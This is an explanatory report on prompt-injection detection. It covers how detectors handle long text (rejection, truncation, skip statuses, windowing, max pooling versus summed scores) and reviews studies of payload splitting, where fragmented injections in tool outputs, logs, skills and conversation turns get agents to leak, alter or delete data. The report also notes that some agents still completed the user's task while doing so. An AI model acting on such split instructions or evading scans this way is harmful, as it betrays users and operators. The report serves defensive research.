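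He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Overflip* that lengthening a text could flip its label from malicious to harmless in five of nine small detectors.

The best length therefore depends on the detector and the text. If a detector raises most of its false alarms on short text, an operator could join neighbouring fields into one scan unit instead of skipping them. This might remove many of the false alarms while keeping coverage the same. Joining fields would change little for a detector that saturates after one sentence, and it could lower recall for one prone to dilution. The contract study did not test this.

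### Re-checking alerts instead of suppressing them

Heimann and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models as detectors. They preferred a cascade, in which a mid-priced model checks every window and a stronger, more expensive model re-checks only the flagged windows. They compared it with a simpler rule that suppresses low-confidence alerts.

| Handling of alerts | False positive rate | Recall | Harmless control flagged |
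|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model re-checks them | 0.00% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Low-confidence alerts are suppressed | 0.53% | 84.4% | 65.0% |

The cascade did better on all three measures, and the last column probably shows why. Most of the false alarms on the harmless control survived the suppression rule, so the model must have assigned them high confidence. A confidence cutoff cannot remove these errors, and it can also discard correct, low-confidence alerts. The cascade can instead use a second model to check the text again.

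A detector with a measured false-alarm rate of 0.00% may still raise false alarms. Finding none in 500 harmless texts, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%.

The cascade cost 6.5 times less than using the stronger model for everything, and its performance was close. If the first model costs *c*₁ per window, the second costs *c*₂, and the first flags a share *a* of the windows, the average cost is

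*c*₁ + *a* × *c*₂

A 6.5-fold reduction means this total was about 15% of *c*₂, so the first model flagged at most about 15% of the windows. If it had flagged most contract text, there would have been almost no reduction. When injections are rare, *a* is close to the first model's false positive rate, so an operator can estimate this total from harmless traffic.

Re-checking alerts with a second model can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover an injection that the first model missed. The second model may also reject correct alerts. In this study, the stronger model was too strict about scope claims, and a cheaper model detected more of them.

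Kramár and colleagues used a different cascade for cyberattack requests. They accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sent the other cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. This method can recover some of the first detector's misses, but only those with scores in the uncertain range. That may be a serious limitation for small injection detectors, because all three in *Confidently Wrong* gave more than half of the injections in a standard set of direct attacks a score below 0.03. To catch those, the operator would have to re-check texts with scores close to zero, including many harmless ones.

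The evidence for the contract cascade has other limits. The researchers planted all the injections themselves, and each one targeted a single review question in an English-language US commercial contract. They measured cost at list prices in October 2026, on one collection and one question, and did not measure delay. Ivo sells AI contract review to legal teams, according to CodeX TechIndex's *Ivo*, so the researchers have a commercial interest in showing that language models can do this job. They took some precautions against bias. The cascade used a Claude model, so they had another company's model, GPT-6 Astra Light, write the later set of test sentences. A third company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with 91.7% of the labels. They also released their test passages and prompts, so others can repeat the work on the public contracts.

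Heimann and colleagues recommend sending alerts to a lawyer instead of blocking the review automatically, because automatic blocking could give companies with longer or more heavily formatted contracts worse service for reasons unrelated to risk. But they acknowledge that a lawyer who receives too many false alarms may start ignoring alerts.

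## What happens to text that is too long for the detector?

Most detectors can read only a limited amount of text in one call, so an operator needs a rule for anything longer. The detector can reject the text, truncate it, skip it, or split it into windows and combine the results.

| Rule | Text the detector does not score | Does the model receive that text? | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
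| Reject | All of it | No | There was an error, though perhaps not why |
| Truncate | Everything past the limit | Yes | Often nothing |
| Skip | All of it, or an unknown part | Depends on the operator's settings | The detector skipped the text, if the service reports this |
| Split into windows | None | Yes, if no window raises an alarm | A verdict on each window, but none on the text as a whole |

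### Rejecting long text

Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, an early page about the company's injection detectors, gives a limit of 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and another 10,000 for documents. Longer input produces an error. At about four characters per token, 10,000 characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens.

Rejection doesn't reduce coverage, because the model never receives the text either. But it prevents people from working with long documents. The median contract in Heimann and colleagues' private collection has about 6,300 tokens, or roughly 25,000 characters, two and a half times the limit. For text over the limit, rejection is equivalent to a detector that flags everything, with recall and false positive rate both at 100%.

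The operator may not be able to tell from the error why a request was rejected. In Azure API Management, a service for controlling traffic to other software, a request over the character limit produces error code 403. According to Microsoft, so does a request in which the detector finds malicious content. An operator who counts all these errors as attacks will include some long, harmless documents. Recording the length of each rejected request would identify most of these documents.

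### Truncating without notice

A truncating detector scores only the beginning of a text. For the detectors that Liu compared, the cut-off would be between 512 and 2,048 tokens. The main model usually has a far higher limit and processes the whole text.

A limit like this can go unnoticed. Model Armor is a Google Cloud service that screens prompts and responses for injections and other risks. An older page of its documentation gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for injection detection. Google Cloud warned that accuracy would fall above the limit, "but no error is returned". An operator therefore could not tell from the response whether a clean result applied to the whole document or only part of it.

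Truncation reduces recall from *r* to (1 − *q*)*r*, the same formula as for a minimum-length gate. Here *q* is the share of injections past the cut-off. If injections were equally likely to appear anywhere in a 6,300-token contract, a detector that read only the first 2,000 tokens would miss 68% of them because of truncation alone, and a recall of 90% would fall to 29%. An attacker may choose where to put an injection, so an operator can't count on an even spread.

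### Skipping text and reporting it

Google Cloud has since raised Model Armor's limit and started reporting when a text exceeds it. The table lists these changes, based on Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* and the service's documentation. The last column applies each limit to the longest contract in the contract study, at 182,367 tokens.

| Date | Limit for injection detection | Result for longer text with no match | Highest possible coverage of the longest contract |
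|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2,000 tokens | No error | 1% |
| July 2025 | 10,000 tokens | Skip status | 5% |
| August 2026 | 65,536 tokens | Skip status, now with a reason | 36% |

The current limit covers almost any email or web page and most contracts. Real-time streaming mode, where an application sends its text in chunks, has no token limit, but this does not guarantee that the filter considers the whole text together.

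The skip status, EXECUTION_SKIPPED, has a slightly misleading name. Google Cloud returns it for a text over the limit only if the filter has found no match. If the filter finds an attack, the service reports a match as usual, which implies that the filter reads at least part of some texts over the limit. A match therefore means the same thing for a long text as for a short one, but a text with the skip status may still contain an injection.

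In one case, a skip can hide a detection, so an operator who treats every skip as harmless would discard a possible alert. In September 2026, Google Cloud introduced exclusion rules, which let operators suppress false alarms on chosen words or patterns. Model Armor checks these rules against only about the first 130,000 tokens. If the filter finds a match in a longer text and no exclusion applies in that first part, the service returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED, because an exclusion might have applied later in the text. An accompanying message distinguishes this case from an ordinary skip.

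Skips do not appear in the field that records matches, so an application that needs to detect them must also check whether the filters ran. Google Cloud's response-format reference, *SanitizationResult*, lists one field for whether a filter found a match and another for whether it ran. A summary field has the value SUCCESS if all the filters ran, PARTIAL if some did not, and FAILURE if none did.

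Reporting a skip does not protect the model unless other software acts on the report. One example of such software is LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to models and can run detectors on the way. Model Armor does not scan files over 4 MB. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, the gateway blocks requests with such files by default and gives the file's size as the reason. It also withholds any tool result that is too large for Model Armor to scan fully. If the operator sets fail_on_error to false, the gateway passes both the file and the tool result to the model without a complete scan.

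That option also covers network failures and other errors. An operator might turn it off to keep an application running when Model Armor is unavailable, without intending to let oversized documents through. LiteLLM has a narrower option for attachments that are only links and so contain nothing to scan. It does not apply to oversized documents, because LiteLLM's developers expect most operators to want those blocked.

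Amazon's equivalent service returns the number of characters guarded and the total number of characters, according to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*. An operator could divide the first by the second to get the share of submitted text that was guarded, and track it over time. That share doesn't account for text the application never submitted, such as a tool output that goes directly to the model.

### Splitting text to fit the limit

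Splitting a long text into segments lets a detector score all of it, so the operator doesn't have to refuse it. Meta recommends splitting for Prompt Guard and suggests scanning the segments in parallel.

Several gateways split text to fit Azure's 10,000-character limit. In LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail*, the gateway splits the text between words, sends each chunk to Azure separately, and blocks the whole request if Azure flags any chunk. TrueFoundry keeps its chunks to 9,500 characters because its gateway and Azure count characters differently. It splits at a paragraph break if it can, and otherwise at the end of a line, the end of a sentence or a space. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that "never truncates content to fit" and has no maximum number of chunks.

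The main drawback is delay. API7's gateway checks chunks one after another, while TrueFoundry's checks up to ten at once. The longest contract in the contract study has roughly 730,000 characters, so it would need at least 73 chunks of 10,000 characters or 77 of 9,500. If each call took 0.2 seconds, checking the chunks one at a time would take about 15 seconds, and checking ten at once would take about 1.6. LiteLLM and TrueFoundry stop sending chunks once Azure flags one, so harmless documents take the longest.

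The scanning itself is cheap. Azure bills each chunk in units of 1,000 characters, rounded up. At $0.38 per thousand units, the price in LiteLLM's sample configuration, scanning the longest contract would cost about $0.28.

Splitting can also leave part of the text unchecked if the call for one chunk fails and the others succeed. TrueFoundry's gateway retries some failed calls. If a chunk still has no result, the gateway always blocks the request when Azure has flagged another chunk. Otherwise, the operator's settings determine whether to block it.

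A split may also cut an injected sentence in two, so that neither window contains all of it. With 512-token windows, a 30-token sentence at a random position has about a 6% chance of crossing a boundary. Splitting at paragraph breaks avoids most of these cuts, and overlapping the windows can too. F5's *Prompt Guard*, which documents an experimental detector for the company's gateway, describes 512-token windows that each share half their tokens with the next. Any passage of up to 256 tokens then appears whole in at least one window. In Azure API Management, windows do not overlap unless the operator sets an overlap.

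Overlapping the windows by half nearly doubles the work. A 6,400-token contract fills 13 windows without overlap and 24 with it. If every window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would rise from 12% to 21%. The real increase is probably smaller, because neighbouring windows share text and are likely to produce some of the same errors.

### Why the highest window score can miss an injection

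LiteLLM and TrueFoundry block a request if Azure flags any chunk. The equivalent for a detector that gives numerical scores is max pooling, which compares the highest chunk score with the threshold.

Taking the highest window score works well for an injection that sits in one place, because the harmless windows don't lower the result. If one of 13 windows scores 0.95 and the rest score close to zero, the highest score is well above a threshold of 0.5, while the average is only about 0.07.

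But max pooling also ignores every score except the highest. A text with three neighbouring windows at 0.32 gets the same verdict as a text with one window at 0.32 and the rest at zero, although three raised scores in a row are probably stronger evidence. It can detect an injection only if at least one window contains enough evidence to cross the threshold by itself.

In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that instructions spread thinly through a very long input could pass widely used detectors, while the models they protected still recognised the intent. Dilution inside a window is a separate problem, in which harmless text hides a complete instruction.

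Overlapping windows help when a boundary divides evidence that is close together, but not when the evidence is far apart. Overlap adds windows that start at more positions, but each one is still only 512 tokens long, so none can contain all the relevant parts of a text if they are spread over 3,000 tokens. A longer window could contain more of them, but dilution inside it might be worse.

The problem also affects text that no one has arranged to avoid detection. Zhou and colleagues point out that long documents and conversations naturally spread their meaning over distant passages.

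### Adding up weak evidence

Another option is to add the window scores together, but harmless windows also tend to score slightly above zero, so a long enough document would eventually cross any threshold. Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that first subtracts a background level from each score, then adds only what remains in neighbouring windows.

They set the background level, *b*, from the detector's scores on 2,000 harmless long inputs. They chose the 99th percentile, which was 0.1093, and report that it also performed well on 1,000 other inputs. If window *i* has a score of *s*ᵢ, its excess is

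*e*ᵢ = max(0, *s*ᵢ − *b*)

The rule looks for runs of at least two adjacent windows that all score above *b*. For a run from window *j* to window *k*, the total is

*e*ⱼ + … + *e*ₖ

The rule uses the run with the largest total, or a total of zero if the text has no runs. It flags the text when the total reaches 0.5, the detector's original threshold. Zhou and colleagues require at least two adjacent windows because false alarms in harmless text tended to involve one isolated window, while injections the detector had missed often raised the scores of several windows in a row.

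Their example is a text that the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed. Three adjacent windows scored above the background level.

| Window | Score | Excess over 0.1093 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3184 | 0.2091 |
| Second | 0.3218 | 0.2125 |
| Third | 0.3157 | 0.2064 |
| Total | | 0.6280 |

Max pooling gives this text a score of 0.3218, below the threshold of 0.5. The summed excess is 0.628, so the new rule flags it.

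Zhou and colleagues checked the rule only on this case. Summing recovered an injection that max pooling missed, but one case can't establish how often that would happen or how many false alarms summing would add. They describe the rule as an initial mitigation and leave open whether it would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

An operator who tries the rule should also keep max pooling. If one window scores 0.95 and its neighbours score below the background level, there is no run of two, and the summed excess is zero. Max pooling would catch this injection easily.

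Long harmless documents could also cause false alarms. If every window of a document scores 0.15, each has an excess of 0.0407, and 13 windows add up to 0.53, which is enough to trigger an alarm. Thirteen windows of 512 tokens is about the length of a median contract. Some detectors may well give whole documents raised scores like this, since ProtectAI v2's scores in the contract study depended far more on the contract than on the inserted text. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the background level may need adjusting for other subjects and very long inputs, so an operator would have to measure it on harmless documents of the kind the system handles.

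The example used windows without overlap. Overlapping windows would need their own calibration too, because when neighbouring windows share half their text, the same suspicious words can raise both scores and be counted twice in the sum.

The rule also requires numerical scores. TrueFoundry notes that Prompt Shields returns only a yes or no for each request, so a gateway that splits text for it has no weak scores to add up.

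Zhou and colleagues suggest three other defences. Developers could train detectors on examples in which the evidence is spread out, although this might increase false alarms on long harmless text. A detector could collect the most suspicious fragments from a long text and score them again together. The operator could also give the main model only the text that the detector has inspected. This truncates the text for both the detector and the model, so nothing unscored reaches the model. That might be acceptable for sorting emails by subject, but a model reviewing a contract has to read every clause.

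## Do models act on instructions that arrive in pieces?

Skipping text or scoring it in separate windows is riskier if a model will act on an instruction that no single scan unit contains, and some models will. In the most direct test so far, one model carried out an attacker's goal in 91% of cases after reading it in fragments, while another did so in 9%. Fragments not adapted to the target rarely worked on any model.

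### Payload splitting in chat models

Splitting an instruction into pieces is an older idea than today's agents. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, called it payload splitting, after a computer security trick in which an attacker splits a malicious program into parts that each look harmless to a scanner. In their version, a user splits a forbidden request and the chat model puts it back together. They tried 25 scenarios, including scams and hate speech, against OpenAI's defences. The defences blocked 12 of the requests when made plainly, and splitting got 11 of those 12 through. OpenAI then blocked many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked. The idea also had other names, one of which *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) traces to 2022.

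More capable models were not always safer. In *Jailbroken* (2023), an automated form of splitting got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 34% of cases and from Claude v1.3 in 59%, but it did not work on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because that model could not follow the complicated input. The paper argues that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and small classifiers are far less sophisticated than that. Splitting still worked in 2024, when *Jigsaw Puzzles* reported success rates of 71.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 80.6% on GPT-4o, the two most resistant of the five models it tested.

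In all of these tests, the user wanted the harmful answer and supplied every piece, whereas in indirect injection an outsider supplies the fragments and the user wants something else. Guidance for operators often uses the example of job applications. Cloudflare gives a hypothetical prompt spread across a résumé, a cover letter and a portfolio link. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) describes fragments in different sections of a résumé, which a screening agent combines when it summarises those sections.

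Some applicants hide prompts in their résumés. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports a rate of about 1%, after a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. But that figure covers hidden prompts in general, so it is not evidence that applicants split them into pieces.

### Requests that a model has to infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested whether models refuse a harmful request when they first have to work out what it is. They gave fifteen models 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. The text contained either the whole request, as a control, or two, three or four fragments of it. The fragments appeared either alone or within 16,000 or 64,000 tokens from unrelated books. The user's question was always the same and mentioned nothing harmful.

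An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 5. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it fully carried out the harmful request. The table gives the share of safe replies for seven of the models. The figures for split requests are averages over the three ways of splitting.

| Model | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Split request, no other text | Split request, 64,000 tokens |
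|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Average of all fifteen | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Splitting the request lowered the average more than adding text did. Splitting alone lowered it from 100% to 55%. With added text, it fell to 43% at 16,000 tokens and hardly changed after that.

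The models had little trouble putting the fragments together. When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same ways, GPT-oss-20b worked out the intended request in at least 95% of cases at every length. When harmful requests were split into four fragments and the text was 64,000 tokens long, only 40% of its replies were safe.

GPT-oss-120b replied safely more often when it reasoned more. At 64,000 tokens, its replies were safe 12% of the time at the low reasoning setting, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Fu and colleagues also read GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning at 16,000 tokens. The model combined the fragments without recognising that the result was harmful in 72.7% of cases at the low setting and 13.0% at the high setting. Schulhoff had suggested in *Payload Splitting* that a model busy deciphering a complicated input stops checking whether the request is acceptable. The results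 fit that explanation but don't prove it.

Safety training also helped. One method raised a small model's share of safe replies to split requests from 34.2% to 82.3%, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts that the model refused from 1.6% to 41.2%.

The comparison between whole and split requests probably overstates the effect of splitting. The control text contained only a request, so the model had to supply the harmful information itself. Many of the fragments contained technical details of the answer, so a model could get the worst score partly by restating what it had read. Some of the gap may exist because models are more willing to summarise harmful material than to produce it.

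### Fragments in an agent's tool outputs

Fu and colleagues studied harmful requests, not injections, and the user's own question directed the model to the fragments. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) placed fragments in content that an agent reads while doing something else. They tested seven models in simulated email, the code-hosting site GitHub and the workplace chat service Slack. Each environment had three ordinary user tasks, each paired with nine attacker goals: three for leaking data, three for damaging a reputation and three for deleting data. This makes 81 pairs per model.

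The attacker controlled some of the emails, repository content or messages, but not the user's task or the operator's instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent used its tools to carry out the attacker's goal. GPT-4o classified each attack as a success or failure based on the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment.

The researchers compared fixed fragments with fragments adapted to the target agent over repeated trials. They adapted complete instructions in the same way, with the same number of trials. In the fourth column, 8,000 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the adapted fragments. In the last column, the fragments were in separate tool outputs, with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of unrelated text in total.

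| Model | Fixed fragments | Adapted complete instructions | Adapted fragments | Adapted fragments, separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.6% | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% / 44.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 7.4% | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% / 51.9% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% / 3.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.7% | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% / 77.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.7% | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% / 96.3% |
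| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% / 59.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Average | 5.1% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% / 47.6% |

The fixed fragments used Fu and colleagues' approach, which had worked far better on a chat model. With two fragments in 16,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 had given unsafe replies to 82% of the requests and GPT-5.1 to 42%. As agents, the same models acted on fixed fragments in 2.5% and 3.7% of cases. One likely reason is that the user had asked for something unrelated, so only the attacker's text told the agent to use the fragments. Taking an unauthorised action is also a bigger step than writing a reply.

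Adapted fragments did better than adapted complete instructions on every model, but for GPT-4.1 the difference was one case out of 81. One of three other methods tested for adapting complete instructions reached 66.7% on GPT-4.1 and 84.0% on Ministral, well above the results for fragments, so an attacker would not always gain by splitting an instruction.

Qwen-3.6 is the more worrying case. Adapted fragments succeeded 71.6% of the time, while none of the four methods that used complete instructions succeeded more than 17.3% of the time. An operator who saw only the results for complete instructions might have considered the model fairly safe. A good result on a standard injection test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles split instructions.

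Only seven attacks (8.6%) succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest of the three OpenAI models, and all seven were in email. The rate rose to 14.8% with 16,000 tokens of surrounding text. Complete instructions rarely worked on it either, so it seems to resist injections in general. Lee and colleagues do not explain why, and they tested no Claude or Gemini model, so it is unclear how many other recent models would do as well.

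Agents sometimes completed the user's task even when the attack succeeded. On average, they completed the task in 49.4% of cases under attack. For Gemma, the attack succeeded in 74 of 81 cases and the agent completed the user's task in 38, so both happened in at least 31. Those users would have received what they asked for, with no obvious sign that the agent had done anything else.

### How to read the 61.4%

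The 61.4% figure is the share of cases in which at least one of up to 129 attempts succeeded, not how often a given set of fragments works. Lee and colleagues assumed an attacker who could run the same agent repeatedly and see its tool calls. That is realistic when the agent is a widely sold product that the attacker can also buy, but less so when the attacker is a job applicant who doesn't know what software an employer uses. The 5.1% for fixed fragments is probably a better guide to the applicant's situation, although the study did not test whether fragments adapted to one agent work on another.

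The study also reports no result for fixed complete instructions. The 5.1% result shows that adaptation matters a great deal for fragments, but it doesn't show whether an attacker who cannot adapt would do better with a complete instruction.

The advantage of fragments over complete instructions does not seem to be luck. The researchers repeated both procedures three times on four models, and fragments had the higher average on every model. For Qwen-3.6, the averages were 68.3% with fragments and 8.2% with complete instructions.

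### What the controls show

Lee and colleagues tested complete and split instructions with and without surrounding text to see what made the fragments work. They used the four models on which splitting had helped the most, so these averages are higher than they would be for all seven.

| | No surrounding text | 8,000 tokens of surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
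| Fragments | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Complete instructions worked about as well with or without surrounding text, but the fragments never worked without it. The surrounding text didn't need to be very long. Across all seven models, the fragments worked an average of 54.1% of the time with 2,000 tokens of it, not far below the 61.4% with 8,000.

The zero success rate is hard to explain, because two fragments side by side nearly form a complete instruction, and complete instructions worked almost a third of the time. Fu and colleagues also found that splitting worked with no other text. Lee and colleagues don't explain the result, and the cause could be specific to their set-up.

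This matters for minimum-length gates, which would skip fragments in short fields. In a real system, short fields rarely reach the model alone. A personnel record with dozens of fields, or an agent's earlier tool outputs, could surround them with thousands of tokens of text, so the zero may not mean that such fragments are harmless in practice. Neither study put its fragments in short fields, so it is still unknown whether models would act on them there.

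Another control tested whether the agents needed the fragments. Each attack contained the fragments and a general instruction to use them, which did not name the goal. Lee and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded, replaced one or both fragments with neutral text of the same length, and ran each version three times. No attack succeeded when both fragments were replaced, and between 0% and 29.3% succeeded when only one was, depending on the model and environment. So the agents got the goal from the fragments, and usually needed both.

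In the exceptions, one fragment must have contained enough for the agent to guess the rest. Lee and colleagues required every fragment to be incomplete, but they report no independent check of the final fragments. They also don't report how often the intact attacks succeeded when repeated. An attack that worked once may fail the next time by chance, so removing a fragment may account for only part of the drop.

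The test with separate tool outputs most closely matches a detector that scores one output at a time. Attacks succeeded in 40.7% of cases with 8,000 tokens of unrelated text and 47.6% with 16,000. When the fragments were separated, success at 8,000 tokens fell from 71.6% to 3.7% for Qwen-3.6 but rose from 61.7% to 85.2% for Ministral. The researchers also changed other parts of the attack for this test, so these differences are not the effect of separation alone. The test still shows that some agents will act on an instruction even when no single tool output contains all of it. It does not cover boundaries between scan units that fall elsewhere than between tool outputs.

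### Would a detector have missed the fragments?

Lee and colleagues tested whether agents comply with split instructions, but they did not run any detectors to see whether they would miss them. To avoid an alarm, an attacker would need every unit to score low, including the one with the general instruction to use the fragments. Prompt-injection detectors are trained to find instructions from untrusted sources, so a detector might flag that unit even if both fragments looked harmless. However, the attacks were adapted only to the agents. An attacker who could also test against the detector might find versions that evade it and still get the agent to comply.

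Fu and colleagues had a separate model check all 300 of their split requests. The check found that no fragment stated a whole request, but in 53.7% of the requests at least one fragment contained some sign of harm. A harmful-content filter that read one fragment at a time could have detected only those requests. This result may not carry over to prompt injection, because an injected goal can be an ordinary action, such as forwarding a report, that is harmful only because the user did not ask for it.

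A check on the agent's actions does not depend on recognising the fragments. In Lee and colleagues' test, an attack succeeded only if the agent used a tool to do what the attacker wanted, so such a check would have had a chance to stop it no matter how the instruction arrived.

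## Which boundaries between scans can an instruction cross?

A detector that scores text piece by piece creates a boundary between each piece and the next. Lee and colleagues showed that some agents will follow an instruction split across two tool outputs. There are also boundaries between fields, passages of a document, files, turns of a conversation and sessions. Researchers have tested some of these, but for others there is only a demonstration or an argument.

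### Who does the splitting

A third party supplies the fragments in a split injection, whereas in task splitting the user supplies them to get a forbidden request past the model's safeguards. Studies of the two often appear side by side but test different defences. When the user is the attacker, there may be no injected text for a detector to find.

In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction when they classify injections. They call an injection multi-payload if it needs complementary instructions or data from more than one input that the attacker controls. A single instruction that takes the agent many steps to carry out is still single-payload. They classified the attacks in nine benchmarks and found that most were single-payload. One exception is StepJack, which tests agents that operate a graphical interface against attacks spread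 over several pieces of outside content. A detector can therefore do well on most of these benchmarks without being tested on a split injection.

### Fields of one record

Some detectors, including StackOne's, score each field of a record separately, but the agent usually receives the whole record, often along with many others. The closest evidence comes from security logs, where each entry describes one event, such as a failed login, and may include text that an outsider typed. According to *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a common design for AI security assistants puts a batch of logs into the model's context and asks for a classification, a summary or a recommended response.

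Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, built a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them adversarial. They tested three commercial models against attacks meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, leak information or take over the model's output. In the baseline condition, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. When the researchers split injections across several entries to get past filters that judge each entry separately, the success rate was 76.4%, so splitting seems to have made the attacks only slightly less effective.

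The researchers also tested three mitigations together: filtering the input, strengthening the prompt's instructions and validating the output. The combination reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, to a success rate of 8.4%. These figures imply a starting rate of about 87.5%, which is close to the highest baseline rate and well above the 76.4% for split injections. So the reduction probably describes whole injections, and the mitigations may do better or worse against split ones. Output validation seems the most likely of the three to help against split injections, because it checks the model's answer and doesn't need to recognise the fragments, but the combined result doesn't show how much each mitigation contributed.

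Other models may be much harder to attack through logs. In *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark of whole injections in cloud logs, attack success ranged from 0% to 86.2% across models. The 76.4% result also concerns separate log entries rather than fields within one entry. A log entry can contain a sentence or more, while a field in a personnel record may contain only a name or a date. The result shows that models can combine text across records, but it is weaker evidence about the very short fields that a minimum-length gate would skip.

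### Parts of one document

A detector may scan a long document in windows even though the model reads all of it. Retrieval systems, by contrast, cut each document into passages, store them, and give the model only those that seem most relevant to the user's question. In one experiment in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), the researchers ran Prompt Guard on each retrieved passage separately, removed any it flagged, and gave the rest to the model together.

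A split injection is harder to deliver through retrieval. When a detector scans a document in windows, the model still receives the whole document, but a retrieval system passes on both fragments only if it selects the passages that contain them.

Older research treated splitting an injection as an obstacle to the attack. *Neural Exec* (2024) reported that handwritten injections were less effective in a retrieval system because the system often split them into separate passages. However, the study counted an attack as successful only if the injection reached the model in one piece, so it did not test whether a model would act on the pieces.

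Later work suggests that many models would combine the pieces. In Fu and colleagues' study, chat models pieced together requests scattered through 64,000 tokens of text, and in Lee and colleagues' study, agents acted on fragments within long retrieved content. The evidence that models can follow an instruction across a boundary is strongest here. There is less evidence about how detectors would handle the fragments, because neither study ran an injection detector on them.

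### Separate files

Much of the evidence on separate files concerns agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads when a task requires them. According to *Scan Before You Install* (2026), most skill scanners examine one skill at a time, but an agent may use several in one task and pass content between them through shared files or the conversation.

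*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks spread over several skills. One example is a set of skills for reviewing prescriptions. The first plays down a recently discontinued drug, the second lowers the severity of any interaction with it, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. Each change has a plausible reason, but together they keep a serious warning from the doctor.

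In every attack, each altered skill had to pass a security scan by itself, the combination had to cause harm during a realistic request, and undoing any one change had to remove the harm. The researchers collected 213 such cases, with an average of 3.25 skills each, based on real skills from a public marketplace. They ran every case three times on each of 24 combinations of agent software and model. On average, 89.4% of the attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 (76.5%), followed by GPT-5.4 (80.6%), and most often against Qwen 3 72B (97.1%). For any one model, changing the agent software changed the success rate by less than six percentage points.

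The benchmark includes only attacks that had already succeeded in the researchers' own testing, so the 89.4% mostly measures how well those attacks transfer to other systems, not the chance that a new attack would work. Each attack also had to pass a single-skill scan to be included. Zhu and colleagues report that the attacks evaded other scanners too, including ones that examined all the skills together, so a wider scan does not guarantee detection.

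These attacks also differ from a split injection in a document. The user has installed the skills and wants the agent to follow them, and the attacker must control at least two. Zhu and colleagues consider such control realistic because people often install a whole suite from one developer. In the prescription example, each skill makes a small change and the changes together cause the harm, so the agent never has to reconstruct a hidden instruction.

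The same problem can occur inside a single skill. *MalSkills* (2026) describes one that looks like a troubleshooting tool but steals credentials. Its purpose becomes clear only when someone reads the prompt, configuration and code together. Because part of the attack is ordinary code, this example is better evidence for how scanners should work than for whether a model combines written fragments.

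The case that an instruction can be split across everyday files, such as the résumé and cover letter in Cloudflare's hypothetical example, rests mostly on argument. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* that workspace files and logs carry content from one step of an agent's work to another, while many defences assume one continuous conversation. They study attacks on the model's safeguards by users, not by third parties.

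### Turns of a conversation

An operator may scan each message separately as it arrives, but the model usually has the earlier ones too. *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents become less safe when a harmful task is spread over several messages. This is task splitting, because the user sends every message and wants the harmful result.

The researchers collected 365 harmful tasks involving five tools: a file system, a web browser, a terminal, a database and the note-taking service Notion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a conversation of two to seven turns, averaging 3.19. Six models attempted both versions. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had completed the task, refused it or failed for another reason, and agreed with human judges 93.53% of the time.

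The attack success rate was an average of 16 percentage points higher in the multi-turn version. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from about 45% to 72%. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the smallest increase, from about 80% to 89%, partly because it already completed most of the harmful tasks when asked directly. GPT-5.2 had the lowest multi-turn rate that Li and colleagues highlight, at 51%, which was still 14.2 points higher than its single-turn rate.

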